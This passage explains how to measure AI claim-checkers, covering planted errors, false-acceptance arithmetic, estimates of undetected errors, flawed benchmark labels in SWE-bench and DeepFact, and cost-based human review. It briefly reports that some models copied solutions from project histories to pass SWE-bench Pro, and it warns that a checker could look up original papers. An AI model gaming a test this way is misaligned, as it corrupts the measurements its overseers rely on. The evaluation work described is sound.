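A planted error often contradicts text the tester didn't change. If the tester edits the summary to say that clinic D's figure fell by 8 days instead of 6, the table still shows 6. But when a program leaves clinic D out of the mean, the same wrong mean appears throughout the report, and no sentence contradicts it.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on both planted and real errors. The reviewer caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that concerned a paper's main claims. On papers withdrawn by their authors because of real errors, it caught between 16% and 26%, depending on how closely its complaint had to match the author's explanation. Planting may explain only part of this gap. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewer was designed for machine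 learning, and some authors had explained their error too vaguely for an exact match. But the planted text did contain clues, as people who read 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't fit well with the sentences around them.

Planted errors can also be hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak started deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best reviewer caught 27%.

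Training a model on planted errors may not teach it to catch natural ones, even when the planted errors look natural. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice planted errors in multiplication and in small sudoku puzzles. In multiplication, the program that planted the errors could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors exactly. Yet after training, a Gemma model noticed 83% of planted errors in multiplication and only 20% of natural ones. In sudoku, a Qwen model noticed 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. A developer who tunes a checker on planted errors should therefore test it on natural errors too.

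Planted errors are more useful for comparing types of error, or two versions of a checker, than for predicting what share of errors a checker will miss in ordinary use. If a checker accepts 20% of planted errors but 50% of those in the labelled sample, the developer should plan for 50%. The planted errors should be about as subtle as the system's own, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. Developers also have to keep the checker from looking up the original papers. Teo and colleagues warn that a checker with web access could find the original and compare it with the altered version.

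### From error rates to wrong claims

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are wrong. Two checkers each reject 4% of right claims. The first accepts 71% of wrong claims, as small models did on average when they checked their own answers about medical images. The second accepts 20%. (The other figures are invented.)

| | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 29 | 80 |
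| Right claims flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Claims accepted | 935 | 884 |
| Wrong claims among those accepted | 71 (7.6%) | 20 (2.3%) |

Without a checker, 10% of the claims would be wrong, so the first checker improves the output only slightly, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. In general, if a share $\pi$ of claims is wrong, $f$ is the false acceptance rate and $g$ the false rejection rate, then

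$$\text{share of accepted claims that are wrong} = \frac{\pi f}{\pi f + (1-\pi)(1-g)}.$$

This share depends on $\pi$, which experimenters often set themselves. Zhou and colleagues gave their checkers four right and four wrong answers to each problem where possible, which lets them measure both error rates well. With an even split, 43% of the claims the first checker accepts would be wrong, even though its error rates match those in the table. A developer has to combine the error rates from a balanced test with the share of wrong claims in the labelled sample.

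The outcome also depends on what happens to flagged claims. Suppose the generator revises each one, correcting half of the real errors among them and introducing errors into half of the correct claims. With the first checker, it fixes 14.5 errors on average and creates 18, leaving 3.5 more errors than before. With the second, it fixes 40 and creates 18, leaving 22 fewer.

If $u$ is the share of caught errors that the generator fixes and $v$ the share of wrongly flagged claims that it spoils, the average gain per claim is

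$$\pi(1-f)\,u - (1-\pi)\,g\,v.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are equal, 10% of claims are wrong, and the checker rejects 4% of right ones, then revision helps only if the false acceptance rate is below 64%. With a better generator that gets only 2% of claims wrong, revision does harm even if the checker catches every error, because out of 1,000 claims the generator would fix 10 and spoil about 20. A revision step that helped with the old generator can therefore make the new one's output worse.

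### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two checkers can give an estimate of how many errors remain in a report, by a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the first checker finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. If the checkers work independently, the second should find the same share of the first one's errors as of all $N$ errors:

$$\frac{20}{40} = \frac{30}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

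Together they have found 50 different errors, so an estimated 10 remain.

Checkers whose mistakes are correlated tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. Suppose there are still 60 errors and the checkers still find 40 and 30 of them, but 28 are on both lists. The estimated total is now $40 \times 30 / 28 \approx 43$. The checkers have found 42 different errors, so only about one seems to remain, when 18 actually do.

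The estimate can also be too high. If one checker mainly recomputes numbers and the other mainly reads citations, their lists will overlap little even if few errors remain. With only 10 errors in common, the estimate in the first example would rise from 60 to 120. False alarms also raise the estimate, because each usually appears on only one list. Adding five to each list in the first example would raise it to 79, so a person has to confirm the reported errors before the estimate is made.

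Planted errors can help to correct for correlation. If the two checkers together miss 30% of the planted errors, then the 42 natural errors they found are perhaps 70% of the total, which again gives an estimate of 60. Litvak suggests a similar calculation for each type of error. If systems catch 10% of some type, the true number would be ten times what they find. When they catch none, as with the seven omissions, a count of zero could mean that there are no such errors or many. If the planted errors are easier to catch than the natural ones, the estimate will still be too low.

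### Checking the answer key

A small share of wrong labels can badly distort a checker's measured error rates. Suppose labellers get 2% of the 1,000 claims wrong, marking 18 right claims as wrong and 2 wrong claims as right. Their key then lists 116 claims as wrong instead of 100. A perfect checker would accept the 18 that are actually right, and so appear to have a false acceptance rate of 16%.

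Coding benchmarks have had much larger problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects, and hidden tests decide whether a model's fix is right. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In some tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In others, the tests covered problems that the model had not been asked to solve.

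OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set of 500. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of that set. The selection also tended to miss tasks whose tests let wrong fixes pass, since a model would seldom appear to fail them.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Reviews by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

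The best models had by then passed 80.3% of these tasks. If at least 27.4% were broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones, amounting to at least 7.7% of the whole set. Some of these passes may be due to tests that checked too little, and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

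Labels for research reports are even harder to get right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained planted errors. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors.

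The researchers then let AI models challenge the labels. A model that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and a specialist changed the label only if this evidence was stronger than the existing reasons. After three of these audits, with increasingly capable models, 90.9% of the labels on the hidden claims were right. The initial labelling took about two thirds of the specialists' time, and the audits took the rest.

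This method misses wrong labels that the model agrees with, because an audit starts only when the two disagree. For 11% of the hidden claims, the specialist and the model were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. A developer who rechecks labels should therefore also check a random sample of cases where the model and the label agree.

A model that compares the checker's findings with the planted errors also needs testing. The one that Teo and colleagues used as a judge recognised only 86.8% of correct detections. With that judge, a checker that caught 80% of errors would appear to catch about 69%.

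### Allotting human review

Few organisations check every AI output. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a survey by the research company GWI in which 29% of British business leaders said they verified AI outputs most of the time. About two thirds said they had unknowingly acted on outdated information.

Reviewers find errors with the least work by checking flagged claims. With the second checker above, a person who recognises every error finds one for every 1.5 flagged claims reviewed, but only one for every 44 accepted claims. Reviewing the flagged claims before the generator revises them also keeps it from changing the 36 that were correct.

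For accepted claims, the cost of a missed error should decide. Let $p$ be the chance that the claim is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer would notice, $L$ the cost of acting on the error and $c$ the cost of the review. Review is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose a review costs £10 and the reviewer notices 80% of errors. If 2.3% of accepted claims are wrong, a review is worth the money when an error would cost more than about £550. An error in Clinic D's 6-day figure in a staff newsletter would cost much less than that. But if the authority is about to spend £200,000 on the booking system because of the 12% fall in the mean wait, that claim would be worth reviewing even if its chance of being wrong were one in 10,000. The cost of an error includes its effect on everything that depends on the claim, and the system can look up what does in its dependency records.

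The value of $p$ should come from test results for each type of claim. Skepthical missed 53% of planted citation errors in astrophysics and 20% of numerical ones. If 10% of each type were wrong and Skepthical rejected 4% of correct claims, 5.8% of accepted citations would be wrong, compared with 2.3% of accepted numbers. Reviewing citations would then be worth the money once an error cost about £215. The value of $d$ also needs measuring, since the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many errors when working alone.

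Reviewing most disputes may be nearly as good as reviewing all of them. Huang and colleagues calculated the effect of having specialists audit only a random share of the disputes in each round. Auditing three quarters would have brought the labels to 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for auditing all of them and 76.2% for auditing one quarter. Choosing disputes by cost instead of at random should make better use of limited time.

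Reviewers should still check a random sample of accepted claims, including low-stakes ones, because otherwise nobody would notice if the false acceptance rate rose. If the rate is 2.3%, reviewing 50 such claims a month turns up about 14 errors a year, or fewer if the reviewer misses some. That is enough to show within a year that the rate has doubled, but not that it has risen by a tenth.
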